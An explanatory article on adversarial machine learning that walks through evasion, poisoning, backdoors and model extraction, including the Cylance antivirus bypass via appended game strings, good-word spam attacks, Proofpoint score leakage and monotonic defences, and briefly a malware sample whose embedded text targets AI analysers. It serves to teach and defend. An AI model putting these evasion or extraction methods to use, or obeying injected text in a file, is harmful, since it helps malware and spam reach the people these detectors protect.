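# How People Defeat Machine Learning Systems, and the Principles for Securing Them

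## What it means to attack a learned model

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how people deliberately make machine learning systems fail, and of how to stop them. A machine learning (ML) model is a program whose behaviour comes from fitting it to data, whereas an ordinary program follows rules that a programmer wrote. Firms and public bodies use ML models to filter email, flag malicious software, check identities and answer customers' questions. Often somebody profits when the model gets an answer wrong. That person, or a program they use, is called the adversary or attacker.

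Research on attacking machine learning predates the current wave of AI. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, mention work from 2004 on defeating the simple mail filters of the day. In 2013 two groups independently found an effective general method for fooling neural networks. The literature then grew quickly, with more than 11,000 papers appearing between 2021 and July 2024. *Adversarial Machine Learning* is the newest edition of a taxonomy that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes to give security and machine learning specialists a shared vocabulary.

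### A rule that nobody wrote

Suppose a bank decides that a customer may not withdraw more than the balance, and a programmer writes code to enforce that rule. A tester can compare the code with the rule, and if the program allows an overdraft, an engineer can find the line at fault.

The makers of a learned spam filter instead collect many messages, each with a label, spam or genuine. A training procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside it, to reduce a measure of how far the model's answers differ from the labels. Nobody writes down what spam is. The data and the labels "determine the logic of your model", according to *Machine learning principles*, guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). If most of the genuine messages happened to end with a long legal footer, the filter may well treat such a footer as a sign that a message is genuine, and its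 makers may never find out.

A learned model has no specification to check it against. Its makers can test it on more labelled examples, but that is a weaker check. Reading the weights helps little, and Vassilev and colleagues warn that people may be unable to audit weights for vulnerabilities the way they audit open-source code. They add that the widely used learning algorithms lack security proofs like those for some cryptographic algorithms, so developers mostly adopt defences because they seem to work. Researchers can prove some properties of neural networks, mainly smaller ones and with a lot of computation, but they must first state the property formally. They can do this for "the answer stays the same if no pixel changes by more than this much", but not for "the answer is right".

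Training data also include few examples of some kinds of input. Fitting constrains the model's answers fairly tightly where examples are plentiful, but elsewhere the answer is whatever the fitted function happens to yield. A model trained to sort handwritten digits, for example, will return a digit for a photograph of a shoe. NCSC tells designers to plan for error rates that spike on inputs from outside the training sample, and not to rely on the model to detect those inputs. Such inputs turn up by accident in ordinary use, but an attacker can search for them deliberately.

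*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) points out that people can fool hand-written classifiers as well as learned models, and can fool human guards with camouflage and disguise. Its specific concern about learned models is that their failures can be counterintuitive and may not resemble past failures of people or software, and that measuring error on test data may not reveal them.

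### Evasion, stated formally

In an evasion attack, the attacker gives a finished model an input chosen to make it respond wrongly. Write $f$ for the model and $x$ for the input that the attacker starts from. Let $A(x)$ be the set of inputs that the attacker is able to make out of $x$, let $c(x, x')$ be the cost of turning $x$ into $x'$, and let $B$ be the attacker's budget. The attacker wants an $x'$ such that

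$$x' \in A(x), \qquad c(x, x') \le B, \qquad f(x') \text{ is wrong}, \qquad x' \text{ still serves the attacker's purpose.}$$

The set $A(x)$ depends on the physical and practical situation. According to US prosecutors, cited by Vassilev and colleagues, a New Jersey man used wigs to get fake driving licences past the face check of the identity service ID.me as part of a $2.5 million unemployment fraud. $A(x)$ included images of him with different hair, which he could change in a minute, but not images of him with a differently shaped skull.

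An attacker's budget covers money, time, skill and the risk of getting caught. Suppose somebody wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign. Researchers have designed stickers that make a vision model misread one, but Gilmer and colleagues observe that this method takes effort and expertise and may not work on the model in a given car. Knocking the sign over is far easier, requires no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light.

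What counts as a wrong answer depends on the attacker's goal. In a targeted attack, the attacker needs one particular answer, as when a thief with a stolen phone needs the face check to identify them as the owner. In an untargeted attack, any wrong answer will do, as when someone whom a security camera is supposed to recognise and turn away needs it to return anything except their own name. For a chatbot, it is often unclear what counts as a wrong answer. *Position* (2025) makes this point as part of its argument that research on attacks against language models has moved to problems that are harder to define, solve and evaluate than the older ones.

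An attack has to evade the model and still serve the attacker's purpose. Someone who pirates a pay-per-view boxing match, for example, has to get the stream past a copyright detector and keep it watchable. A black screen would evade the detector, but nobody would watch it. The pirate can crop the picture, add a border or film a television showing the match, because viewers tolerate these changes as long as they can follow the fight.

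Much of the research has studied a tidier problem than this. The attacker receives an input $x$ at random and may add a small perturbation $\delta$ to it. In the definition that *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) uses, the model is $\varepsilon$-robust at $x$ if

$$f(x + \delta) = f(x) \quad \text{for every } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon .$$

The norm $\|\delta\|_p$ measures the size of the change. With images and $p = \infty$, the condition allows any alteration in which no pixel changes by more than $\varepsilon$. This lets researchers compare results, but it describes few real attackers. Gilmer and colleagues counted well over fifty papers on defences that used these rules, then looked for a real product whose attacker would need a change that no human could detect. They found no compelling example. The norm also poorly reflects what people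 see. Sliding a picture sideways by one pixel is barely visible, but for most images it makes $\|\delta\|_p$ very large.

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) defines attacks in which the attacker must produce a working object. The definition covers which transformations the attacker can carry out, what the altered object must still do, whether it would look plausible to a human inspector, and whether it would survive routine processing such as image compression or the removal of dead code. The paper focuses on malicious software, where attackers face a further difficulty. A detector works on features, which are numbers computed from a program, and nobody can run that computation backwards. An attacker may therefore know exactly which features would make an app look harmless but not know how to build a working app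 that has them.

One attack automatically transplants working code from harmless Android apps into malicious ones. Each transplant also brings in unintended features, which the search for a successful modification has to take into account. In tests on a collection of about 170,000 apps, the attack evaded both a leading research detector and a hardened version of it, and took a few minutes per app. An earlier attack had only added entries to the file in which an app declares its permissions, so a simple check for unused permissions would have defeated it.

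### Evasion, poisoning and extraction

Unlike evasion, poisoning changes the model itself. The attacker plants data that the model will learn from, so that it later misbehaves. The attacker may want to ruin the model for everybody or to change its answers on only a few chosen inputs. The attacker may also plant a backdoor, which leaves the model's behaviour normal until the input contains a trigger chosen in advance, such as a small white square on a picture. A backdoor usually requires access to both the training data and the later input. All poisoning requires some route into the training process, and developers open one when they collect data from the public web or let a model keep learning from its users.

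Other attacks extract information from a model, and Vassilev and colleagues classify these as privacy attacks. The one that matters most to a model's owner is model extraction, in which the attacker uses the model's answers to queries to build a copy of it or recover its parameters. An exact copy is generally not possible, but one that gives much the same answers is enough for most purposes. Other privacy attacks target the training data. In membership inference, the attacker works out whether a particular record was in the training set, which reveals a person's diagnosis if the set consists of patients with a rare disease.

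Attackers often extract a model to prepare for another attack. Once they have a good copy on their own machine, they can study it for as long as they like, develop an evasion attack against it, and approach the real system only when the attack is ready.

The taxonomy sorts attackers' goals into disrupting a service, making it give wrong outputs, and obtaining confidential information. For models that generate text or images, it adds misuse, in which an attacker gets around the owner's restrictions on output. Such models also face prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in material that a language model reads and the model treats it as an instruction.

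### What the attacker knows

A threat model describes what the attacker wants, knows and can do. The claim that a filter is secure means very little without one. The attacker's knowledge usually depends mainly on their degree of access to the model.

With open-box access the attacker knows the model's internals and can calculate where others must guess. A typical classifier computes a score $h_i(x)$ for each possible answer $i$ and returns the answer with the highest score. To force the answer $t$, the attacker tries to make

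$$\max_{i \neq t} h_i(x) - h_t(x)$$

negative. The expression is the lead that the best rival has over $t$. Knowing the weights, the attacker can use calculus to find which small change to each part of the input shrinks that lead fastest, make the change, and repeat until $t$ wins.

With gray-box access the attacker can run the model on any input but cannot see its weights, like somebody holding a sealed copy. With closed-box access the attacker can only send queries to the system and see its answers. Here it matters a great deal what the answers contain. If the system returns a confidence score, the attacker can alter the input slightly, watch the score move, and estimate the same direction of change that an open-box attacker would compute. If it returns a bare label, the attacker has to feel along the boundary at which the label flips. Even so, Vassilev and colleagues report that recent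 closed-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. (They write white-box and black-box for open-box and closed-box, and use gray-box more loosely, for anything in between, such as knowing a model's design without its weights.)

An attacker can also avoid querying the target model until the attack itself. Models trained for the same task tend to have similar boundaries between their answers, so an attack developed on one often works on another, which researchers call transfer. Transfer weakens any defence that consists of keeping the model secret. It is also one reason to assume open-box access when testing a defence, even if real attackers will probably have less.

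### Average and worst-case performance

Developers usually judge a model by its accuracy, the share of right answers on test data from the same source as the training data:

$$\text{accuracy} = \Pr_{(x,y) \sim D}\left[f(x) = y\right],$$

where $D$ is the distribution of ordinary inputs and $y$ is the right answer for $x$. That is an average. It describes what happens when inputs arrive without regard to the model's weaknesses, and an attacker's inputs do not arrive that way.

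A filter that is accurate on ordinary mail can still fail against an attacker. Suppose a filter stops 99.9 per cent of spam, and each time a spammer randomly rewords a message, the new version has an independent one in a thousand chance of getting through. After 1,000 versions, the chance that at least one has got through is $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or about 63 per cent. After 5,000, it is above 99 per cent. The spammer then sends the successful version to a million people, and the filter's accuracy on that mail is zero. This is about the least sophisticated attack possible, since each attempt ignores the results of the last.

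Security engineers and cryptographers assume a powerful, strategic opponent and study worst-case performance, meaning how a system does on the inputs an adversary would choose. *Fundamentals of Quantum Machine Learning and Robustness* (2026) places classical supervised learning (learning from labelled examples) at the opposite end of the spectrum, which concerns average-case performance.

The usual measure connecting the two is adversarial accuracy, the fraction of test inputs at which no permitted change alters the model's answer. It is a better number for security purposes, but Gilmer and colleagues note that it is still an average over starting points, while a real attacker may be free to choose where to start. Researchers also have to estimate it by attacking the model themselves, and a weak attack makes a defence look strong. By 2018, three papers had together shown that 18 proposed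 defences were weaker than reported. One warning sign is a defence that scores better against a more powerful attacker than against a weaker one, because the more powerful attacker could always copy the weaker one.

A model's average robustness across kinds of attack can be much higher than its robustness to the worst one. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of how researchers test robustness, cites evidence from the literature that contradicts the assumption that such averages approximate the worst case. If a model withstands 90 per cent of one kind of attack, 80 per cent of another and 10 per cent of a third, its average is 60 per cent, but the attacker will use the third kind, which succeeds 90 per cent of the time.

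Improving a model's worst-case performance tends to lower its average performance. Adversarial training, in which developers train a model on attacks so that it learns to resist them, is among the few defences against evasion that have held up reasonably well, but it takes longer than standard training and usually lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proposes a compromise in which the model must withstand most perturbations instead of all of them. That seems sensible against noise, but less so against an attacker, who will look for the perturbations that still work.

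### What a person brings

Most of the mathematics above describes a search that a computer can do. A person brings knowledge of the task to that search. The boxing pirate knows what viewers will tolerate, and a spammer knows what a customer must be able to read before buying. This knowledge narrows an enormous set of possible changes to the few that keep the attack useful. Automated methods struggle to do the same when the object is a program rather than a picture.

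People also guess at what a model relies on. One explanation for adversarial examples (inputs altered so that a model gets them wrong although a person would not) is that models learn features that predict the label well but have little to do with human perception. Someone who suspects that a model relies on such a feature can test this with a single input. Public information can also inform the guess. NCSC notes that reconnaissance is often the first stage of an attack, and that a company which announces the public model it built on may be giving attackers a substitute to practise on.

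Attackers try something, watch what happens and adjust. In the second half of 2020, ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face check with masks, deepfakes, and pictures or videos of other people. An adaptive attacker knows of a defence and changes the attack to get round it. Defences have a poor record against such attackers. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study in which researchers got past 13 published defences by designing an attack for each.

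It matters whether the attacker or the defender moves first. Gilmer and colleagues explain that if the attacker must choose a method first, the defender can collect samples of it and train a model to detect them. If the defender must first commit to one model that has to withstand any attack, the attacker has the advantage. With spam and malware, both sides keep responding to each other, and much depends on which can adapt faster.

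## The antivirus product fooled by text added to malware

Antivirus programs traditionally recognise malware by signatures, which are stretches of code or data from known malicious files. If a criminal alters a file, it can go undetected until the vendor sends out a new signature. CylancePROTECT, made by Cylance, a security firm that BlackBerry bought for $1.4 billion, relied mainly on an ML model instead. The company said it could detect malicious files two years before anybody created them. According to Vice's *Researchers Easily Trick Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus Into Thinking Malware Is 'Goodware'* (2019), Cylance trained the model on about a billion files and retrained it only about every six months.

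In July 2019 Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini of Skylight Cyber, a Sydney security company, got well-known malware past the product by adding text copied from a computer game to the end of the malicious file. Ashkenazy said in SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* that the analysis, bypass and blog post took roughly a week.

### How the researchers found the game

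Ashkenazy and Zini had their own copy of the product. Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) describes how they turned on detailed logging and found that the software recorded a score for each file, from −1000 for the most malicious to +1000 for the most harmless. Mimikatz, a hacking tool that steals passwords, scored −852, even after they had changed one byte of it so that it wouldn't match known signatures. They then wrote a small program that called the scoring component, so they could score any file as often as they liked.

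The engine measured properties of a file, such as its date stamp and number of sections, and turned them into a list of 7,000 numbers. A small neural network reduced the list to a single score. A separate mechanism could then overrule the network. It held a few dozen exceptions, each with its own verdict, and a file that closely resembled one of them got that exception's verdict. Ashkenazy and Zini guessed that Cylance had added the exceptions in a hurry to correct mistakes on particular families of programs.

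The researchers considered disguising malware as one of the excepted programs, but the comparison used thousands of features, and some were very hard to change. So they looked for features that were easy to change and had a large effect on the score. One part of the engine looked up every string in the file (a run of readable characters, such as an error message) in a stored table, and each match raised or lowered some of the 7,000 numbers. Anybody can add strings to a file, but the table contained only hashes, fingerprints that do not reveal the original text, so the researchers could not tell from it which strings counted as good.

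One entry in the list of exceptions gave the researchers a clue because it carried the name of an online game. If Cylance had once had false alarms on the game and retrained the network to accept it, the network might have learned to treat the game's strings as evidence that a file was harmless. The researchers bought the game, extracted about 5 MB of strings from its main program and appended them to Mimikatz. The score went from −852 to +999. They cut the addition to 60 KB by hashing the game's strings and keeping only those in Cylance's table.

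### What the success rates counted

Skylight tested ten malware samples from the Center for Internet Security's list of the most common malware in May 2019 and reported that all ten evaded detection. It also tested 384 malicious files from online repositories. Vice reported that about 84% of these evaded detection after the researchers added the strings. Skylight's figure of "close to 90%" refers to the 88.54% of the same files that evaded detection when the researchers added the strings several times.

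The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) publishes notes on software flaws with US government sponsorship. Its *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) gives two more success rates for the attack. One, about 85%, comes from reports, and CERT/CC did not test it. The other, 50%, comes from Cylance's internal testing. CERT/CC does not say which files Cylance used or how many times Cylance added the strings, so it's hard to tell why Cylance's rate was so much lower.

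The difference would hardly matter to an attacker with a copy of the product, who could send only the files that pass. CERT/CC concluded that the attack would take little effort either way, and that even unsophisticated attackers could carry it out because they would not need to rewrite the malware.

### The word "universal", the fix and the disclosure

Skylight called its method a universal bypass. BlackBerry (2019) disagreed, saying the technique got past only one of the product's anti-malware components, and only in certain circumstances. The product also had defences that monitored memory and scripts.

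The two companies meant different things by "universal". Ashkenazy and Zini meant that one fixed addition worked on almost any malicious program, whereas their earlier bypasses of antivirus products had to be tailored to each file. Even in that sense the word was too strong, as about 11% of their larger sample still failed to get through. But Cylance's point about other components looks weaker because the researchers also ran modified files on virtual machines protected by the product, and no other component stopped the files.

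By 21 July Cylance had changed its cloud scoring and promised an update for customers' machines. It added anti-tampering controls to the component that reads files, changed the model to detect when some features became "proportionally overweight", and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. CERT/CC expected these changes to stop the specific strings from working and to make similar bypasses harder to find. But it thought the remaining features "almost certainly provide adequate freedom for tampering", and advised security firms to keep using signatures and rules alongside machine learning.

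BlackBerry's *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019) reported that SE Labs, a testing company, had modified common malware using Skylight's technique and others, and that the updated product had caught every variation. This is better evidence than a replay of the original attack would be. Still, BlackBerry requested the test, and its account omits the number of files and whether the testers could study the new model as Skylight had studied the old one.

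The researchers had published on 18 July without warning Cylance, although security researchers commonly give a vendor time to repair a flaw first. In SecurityWeek's *Researchers Claim They Bypassed Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus*, Zini defended the decision by saying that this was a bypass and not a software vulnerability, that people disclose bypasses to vendors less often, and that Skylight did not intend to publish what an attacker would need. Cylance complained that it had not been notified beforehand. Loeb (2019), in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*, called the disclosure completely irresponsible.

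CERT/CC evidently did regard the problem as a vulnerability, since it issued a numbered vulnerability note. Skylight had at first withheld details, but on 7 September it named the game, Rocket League, and released the list of strings. It said the bypass still worked on Cylance's home edition. Cylance had had seven weeks to fix it, but the release exposed home users.

### Good words

Spammers had been using much the same trick since the early 2000s. In 2004, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues pointed out in *Adversarial Classification* that data mining algorithms assumed the source of the data did not react to the analysis, which is false of spam and fraud. The following year, Lowd and Meek measured in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* how well good word attacks worked, in which the spammer adds words typical of genuine email.

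The filters they studied add up evidence. Each word $i$ has a weight $w_i$, positive if the word is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in genuine mail. In a naive Bayes filter, one of the simplest kinds, the weight is

$$w_i = \log \frac{P(i \mid \text{spam})}{P(i \mid \text{genuine})},$$

so a word that is ten times as common in genuine mail gets a weight of about −2.3. The filter adds the weights of all the words present to a starting value and blocks the message if the total reaches a threshold.

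The same sum can serve as a malware detector. Suppose that a detector blocks any file with a score of 0 or more (here a high score is bad, the reverse of Cylance's scale), and that a malicious program scores +6. Each harmless-looking string adds −0.5. With twelve strings the score is exactly 0 and the detector still blocks the file. With thirteen it is

$$6 + 13 \times (-0.5) = -0.5,$$

and the file gets through. The malicious code still contributes its full +6, and will do the same damage when it runs.

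Moving the threshold doesn't help much. If the detector blocks everything down to −3, the attacker needs nineteen strings instead of thirteen, which takes no more effort, and the detector will flag many more innocent programs. The defender could instead cap the total amount that harmless strings can subtract from the score. With a cap of 4, the program above could never score below +2, but malware that started at +3 would still pass with seven strings. Cylance's control on "overweight" features may have been something like this cap, though the company did not give details.

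Cylance's neural network was more complicated than a single sum, but its first step was a matrix multiplication, which adds up weighted features. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) shows that when the input to such a network records which features are present, the first layer computes exactly this kind of sum. Harmless features can therefore cancel malicious ones before the later layers can tell them apart. This fits Skylight's finding that repeating the strings improved the score.

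A spammer still has to know which words to add. Lowd and Meek trained two filters, one naive Bayes and one maximum entropy, on half a million messages labelled by Hotmail users, and estimated how many added words would get half of the blocked spam through. Random dictionary words made spam more likely to be blocked, because so much spam already contained them that the filters had learned to treat them as a sign of spam. Frequent English words worked, but it took between 845 and 2,110 of them. The best choices were words common in ordinary writing and rare in spam. With a well-chosen source of ordinary writing, 112 of these were enough against the naive Bayes filter and 149 against the maximum entropy filter.

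All of those attacks worked without any feedback. A spammer who could send test messages and see which ones the filter blocked needed only 30 words. (A filter that reveals its scores gives away more still.)

The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes, but it put far more weight on single features. Its strongest indicator of legitimate mail supplied 63% of what the median blocked message needed to get through, compared with 13% for naive Bayes. Comparing the two filters on ordinary mail alone would not have revealed this weakness. In preliminary tests, frequent retraining made the attacks less effective.

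### A score that cannot fall

If the cap on credit is zero, no string can ever count in a file's favour. The result is a monotonic classifier. Write $x \le x'$ if every feature of $x'$ is at least as large as the same feature of $x$. A classifier $f$ that outputs a suspicion score is monotonic if

$$x \le x' \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) \le f(x').$$

In the example, the file's score would stay at +6 or higher whatever the attacker added, even if the attacker knew every weight.

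The guarantee covers only changes that raise feature values, so the designer has to choose features that attackers cannot easily lower. Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018) did this for Windows programs in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*. Imported library functions are safe to use as features because malware authors can add as many as they like, but to drop one that the malware uses, they must find another way to do its job. The internet addresses that a program contacts are unsafe because an attacker can easily switch to others. An attacker can also replace an import that Windows loads at the start with the same import loaded later, so the researchers merged the two into one feature. They kept 8 of 13 categories of features, at least in part, and trained on more than a million programs. The classifier detected 62% of malware at a false positive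 rate of 1%, about 13% below an ordinary classifier with unrestricted features.

A monotonic detector loses accuracy because it cannot lower a score for signs of harmlessness, which are real evidence. If a legitimate game has every suspicious feature of some piece of malware, the detector must score the game at least as high. The detector's makers can then either accept the false alarm or raise the threshold and miss the malware. Cylance probably faced a similar choice. Ashkenazy told Vice that the bias towards games existed because the product had been producing false alarms on them, and he doubted that Cylance could remove the bias without losing accuracy.

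Microsoft avoids much of the loss in detection by running monotonic models alongside ordinary ones. It added them to its Defender antivirus in late 2018, months before Skylight's post. They detect less malware overall, but the company says one of them protects an average of 200,000 devices a month from malware that its other models miss. Incer and colleagues had considered it difficult for malware to acquire a trusted digital signature, but Microsoft found that criminals have obtained signing certificates by impersonating registered businesses, so its monotonic models don't count a signature in a file's favor.

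In *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* (Chistyakov, Lobacheva and colleagues, 2018), researchers at the antivirus firm Kaspersky applied the idea to programs as they run. Each new line in the log of a program's behaviour can only raise the suspicion score, so a program cannot clear itself by doing harmless things for a while.

A neural network can have only non-negative weights and still not be monotonic. *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) proposed forbidding negative weights in neural networks, including one that reads the raw bytes of a file, but other researchers evaded that network by appending content. *Mal2GCN* (2021) traced the failure to the network's embedding layer, which converts each byte into a set of numbers before the later weights apply. That conversion stops the whole network from being monotonic.

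### Detectors in 2025 and 2026

Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) proved in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* that a monotonic classifier is robust whenever the attacker's available changes can only raise its features. They also proved a converse, that any robust detector is equivalent to a monotonic one applied to suitably processed features. The converse does not show how to find a good robust detector, because the processed feature can always be the robust detector's own verdict, which by assumption the attacker cannot turn from malicious to harmless.

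Their experiments show that resistance to attack depends heavily on the features. They ran eight automated attacks, each limited to one minute, on 200 malicious Windows files per detector. With a standard set of several thousand features, an ordinary neural network withstood the attacks on 82% of files and a monotonic one on only 71.5%. Many of the standard features are proportions, such as the share of a file's text made up of a given character, and an attacker can lower a proportion by adding other characters.

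The researchers then hand-picked 40 features that attackers would find hard to lower. With these features, both the monotonic network and the ordinary network resisted every attack, but the monotonic network was much worse at telling malware from harmless files. Its AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random malicious file above a random harmless one, was 69%, against 89.9% for the ordinary network. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, also resisted every attack and had an AUC of 95.2% when the researchers restricted the standard features to those that known attacks never lowered. The random forest's result shows only that eight particular attacks failed, while the monotonic network's resistance is proven, as long as the designers are right about what attackers can do.

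The attacks have also improved. Earlier methods started a new search for each malicious file. *REPLICANT* (2026) instead uses reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error, to develop a general strategy for choosing which harmless code to transplant into Android malware.

Herzog and colleagues give the broadest recent comparison. They trained detectors on Android apps from 2021, updated them every month with 400 newly labelled apps, and tested them on apps from July 2022 to December 2024. An open-box attacker could add up to 100 pieces of harmless code to each malicious app, each time choosing the piece that lowered the score most. Of the previously published detectors without a monotonic design, all but one missed at least 95.7% of the malware that they had caught before the attack. The exception missed 64.4%. The monotonic detectors missed none of it. (The researchers calculated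 the effect of each addition on the features and did not build every modified app, so this is a stress test of the detectors.)

They measured the drop in performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct. With no attack under way, making a detector monotonic cut F1 by 23% for a linear model, 37% for decision trees and 65% for a neural network. It cut F1 by 20% for their own design, MalSets, from 48.1 to 38.4, which still beat ten of the twelve published detectors. MalSets scores each feature of an app separately on 200 scales, keeps only the highest score on each scale, and combines these scores with non-negative weights, so adding a feature can't lower the result. It also processes the text of each feature's name, so it can use features that first appeared after training.

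Retraining narrowed the gap between the unconstrained and monotonic versions of MalSets. When the modified malware entered the monthly pool for labelling, the share that evaded the unconstrained version fell from 96.5% to 24.5%, and that version's F1 under attack was 36.7, close to the monotonic version's 38.4. Retraining helps only if the modified apps reach a human analyst, and the system sent analysts the apps it was least certain about. When the attacker kept adding code until the detector was confident that the app was harmless, the unconstrained version's F1 dropped to 30.3, while the monotonic version's stayed at 38.4.

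Some analysts now use language models to help examine suspicious files, and a newer kind of added text is aimed at those models. Check Point Research, the research arm of a security firm, described a malware sample from June 2025 that contained text addressed to an AI system that might be analysing the file, a form of prompt injection. A monotonic score does not protect an analyst who relies on a language model's verdict instead.

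Attackers can also remove features from malware or obfuscate (disguise) its code. Herzog and colleagues did not test either method, although they cite work showing that both are feasible. They describe removing the features that mark an app as malicious, without breaking what the malware does, as an open problem. Their guarantee does not cover poisoning of the training data either, which attackers can attempt every month if a detector learns from new apps monthly.

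## The email filter copied from the scores it revealed

Ashkenazy and Zini could score as many files as they liked because they had the antivirus product on their own machine. An email filter runs on servers that the spammer doesn't control, so the spammer normally learns little more than whether a message got through. In 2019 Will Pearce and Nick Landers, security consultants at Silent Break Security, exploited a leak in Proofpoint Email Protection, a commercial filter. The filter wrote its scores into the headers of the emails it checked. Headers are lines of technical information that travel with a message, and mail programs usually hide them.

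Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) explains how an outsider could see these headers. Unless a customer had set the filter to reject mail for non-existent addresses, the filter passed that mail to the customer's own mail server, which could return a "bounce" message with the scores still in it. Anybody could therefore get a message scored by sending it to a non-existent address.

*Proofpoint Functional Extraction* (Pearce and Landers, 2019) describes its code as "stealing scored datasets" to build a copy of the model. MITRE, a US non-profit, recorded the steps in ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion* reproduces them. The email headers contained several scores, so the researchers used correlations to pick the one that best reflected how safe the filter considered an email. This score generally ran from 1 to 999, with higher scores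 meaning safer emails. They then trained a neural network to predict it from the words in each email, ignoring their order.

With the copy on their own machine, the researchers searched for words that had a large effect on the score. "Calculation", "asset" and "tyson" scored well, while "software", "99" and "unsub" scored badly. "Unsub" presumably comes from the unsubscribe links in bulk mail, but a person writing rules by hand would be unlikely to think of "tyson". The researchers then used these results to write malicious emails, which the real filter scored favourably. This is another good word attack, with the words tested on the copy.

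### Proofpoint's objections

NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), the official vulnerability record, covers versions of the product up to 8 September 2019. Proofpoint accepted that the problem affected every version but rated its severity at 3.7 out of 10. Like BlackBerry, it objected that the researchers had attacked only one component. The engine they copied detected spam, not viruses or other malware, and the score they modelled was an interim value that the product did not use directly to block anything.

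An interim score still helps an attacker if it tends to rise and fall with the final one, which weakens that last objection. But neither Proofpoint nor the vulnerability record gives a success rate, so it is hard to tell how much more malicious mail would have reached an inbox.

Proofpoint also said that it updated its spam rules every five minutes. It said the vast majority of its customers used a second engine too, which updated its model in real time and separately for each recipient. Frequent updates make a copy go out of date sooner, though perhaps not by much if the weights of common words barely change. Separate models for each recipient are a better defence, because scores collected through one address poorly predict which emails will get through to another.

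Proofpoint recommended that customers reject mail for invalid addresses at the filter, which stops the bounce messages. Customers could also remove the header, which they mostly used to see scoring results in other software. Proofpoint said that removing it would not make the filter less effective.

### Recovering a model from its scores

*Zen and the Art of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Pearce and Severi, 2021), a set of slides for security testers, ranks model outputs by their usefulness to an attacker. A label alone is good, a label with a score is better, and a score for every possible label is best. An attacker can use scores to guide changes to an input and, for some models, to work out the weights.

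Take a logistic regression, a simple and very common classifier. It has $d$ features, a weight for each of them and an offset $b$, and it returns a probability $p$:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \log\frac{p}{1-p} = w \cdot x + b .$$

The attacker knows $x$ and sees $p$, so every query yields one linear equation in the $d+1$ unknowns. Therefore $d+1$ queries are enough to recover the whole model, as long as the inputs do not all lie on one flat surface (with two features, on one line). Suppose a filter has two features and the attacker asks for three scores:

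| Input $(x_1, x_2)$ | Score $p$ | $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.269 | −1.00 | $b = -1$ |
| (1, 0) | 0.731 | 1.00 | $w_1 + b = 1$ |
| (0, 1) | 0.018 | −4.00 | $w_2 + b = -4$ |

After rounding, $b = -1$ and $w = (2, -3)$. The attacker can now work out the score of any other input without querying the filter. At (1, 1), for instance, the sum is −2 and the score is 0.119.

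Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, tried this on logistic regressions trained on a range of data sets. Copying a model took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and each copy agreed with the original on every input they tested. They also attacked models they had trained on commercial services. On Amazon's, they copied a classifier of handwritten digits with 650 queries, which took 70 seconds and cost seven cents.

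A neural network's equations are not linear, so they have no such simple solution. The attacker instead fits a network to the scores, as a developer would fit one to training data, and may get a slightly different function. Tramèr and colleagues needed 5,410 queries on average to copy small networks with more than 99.9% agreement.

### When only the verdict is visible

Suppose the filter above shows only whether $p$ is at least 0.5, in which case it calls the message spam. The three queries now return "not spam", "spam" and "not spam", which fits infinitely many models. But the attacker can look for the place where the verdict changes. Between (0, 0) and (1, 0) it flips at $x_1 = 0.5$, and ten successive halvings of the interval locate that point to within a thousandth. Between (1, 0) and (1, 1) it flips at $x_2 = 1/3$. The line through these two points is

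$$2x_1 - 3x_2 - 1 = 0,$$

which is the filter's boundary. This took about twenty queries instead of three. The attacker still cannot tell whether the weights are (2, −3) with an offset of −1 or (20, −30) with an offset of −10, since both models give the same verdict everywhere. For evasion, the boundary is enough.

Lowd and Meek devised a way to copy a model without seeing its scores. In tests by Tramèr and colleagues, it needed about 2,050 queries on average, fifty times as many as with scores. It also assumes that the attacker can vary a feature smoothly, whereas an email either contains a word or does not. In another method, which avoids this problem, the attacker trains a rough copy, queries the original on the inputs that the copy classifies with the least confidence, and retrains the copy on the answers. With 827 queries on average, this produced copies of linear models that matched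 the originals on over 99% of inputs.

An attacker who only wants to evade a model can succeed with a much less accurate copy. Tramèr and colleagues cite an attack on neural networks in which the copy agreed with the target only about 80% of the time, yet inputs designed to fool the copy were likely to fool the target. Pearce and Landers relied on this kind of transfer, which also occurs between Go programs.

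### Hiding scores, rounding them and limiting queries

Hiding the scores meant that copying a linear model took about fifty times as many queries in these tests, and copying a model with several possible answers took about a hundred times as many. Proofpoint's customers lost little when the scores were hidden. A bank would lose more if its staff used a fraud score to decide which payments to check first. The bank could show the score to its staff and hide it from customers, in line with the principle of limiting what an adversary knows. But a filter can't easily hide its verdict from a spammer who has a mailbox it protects.

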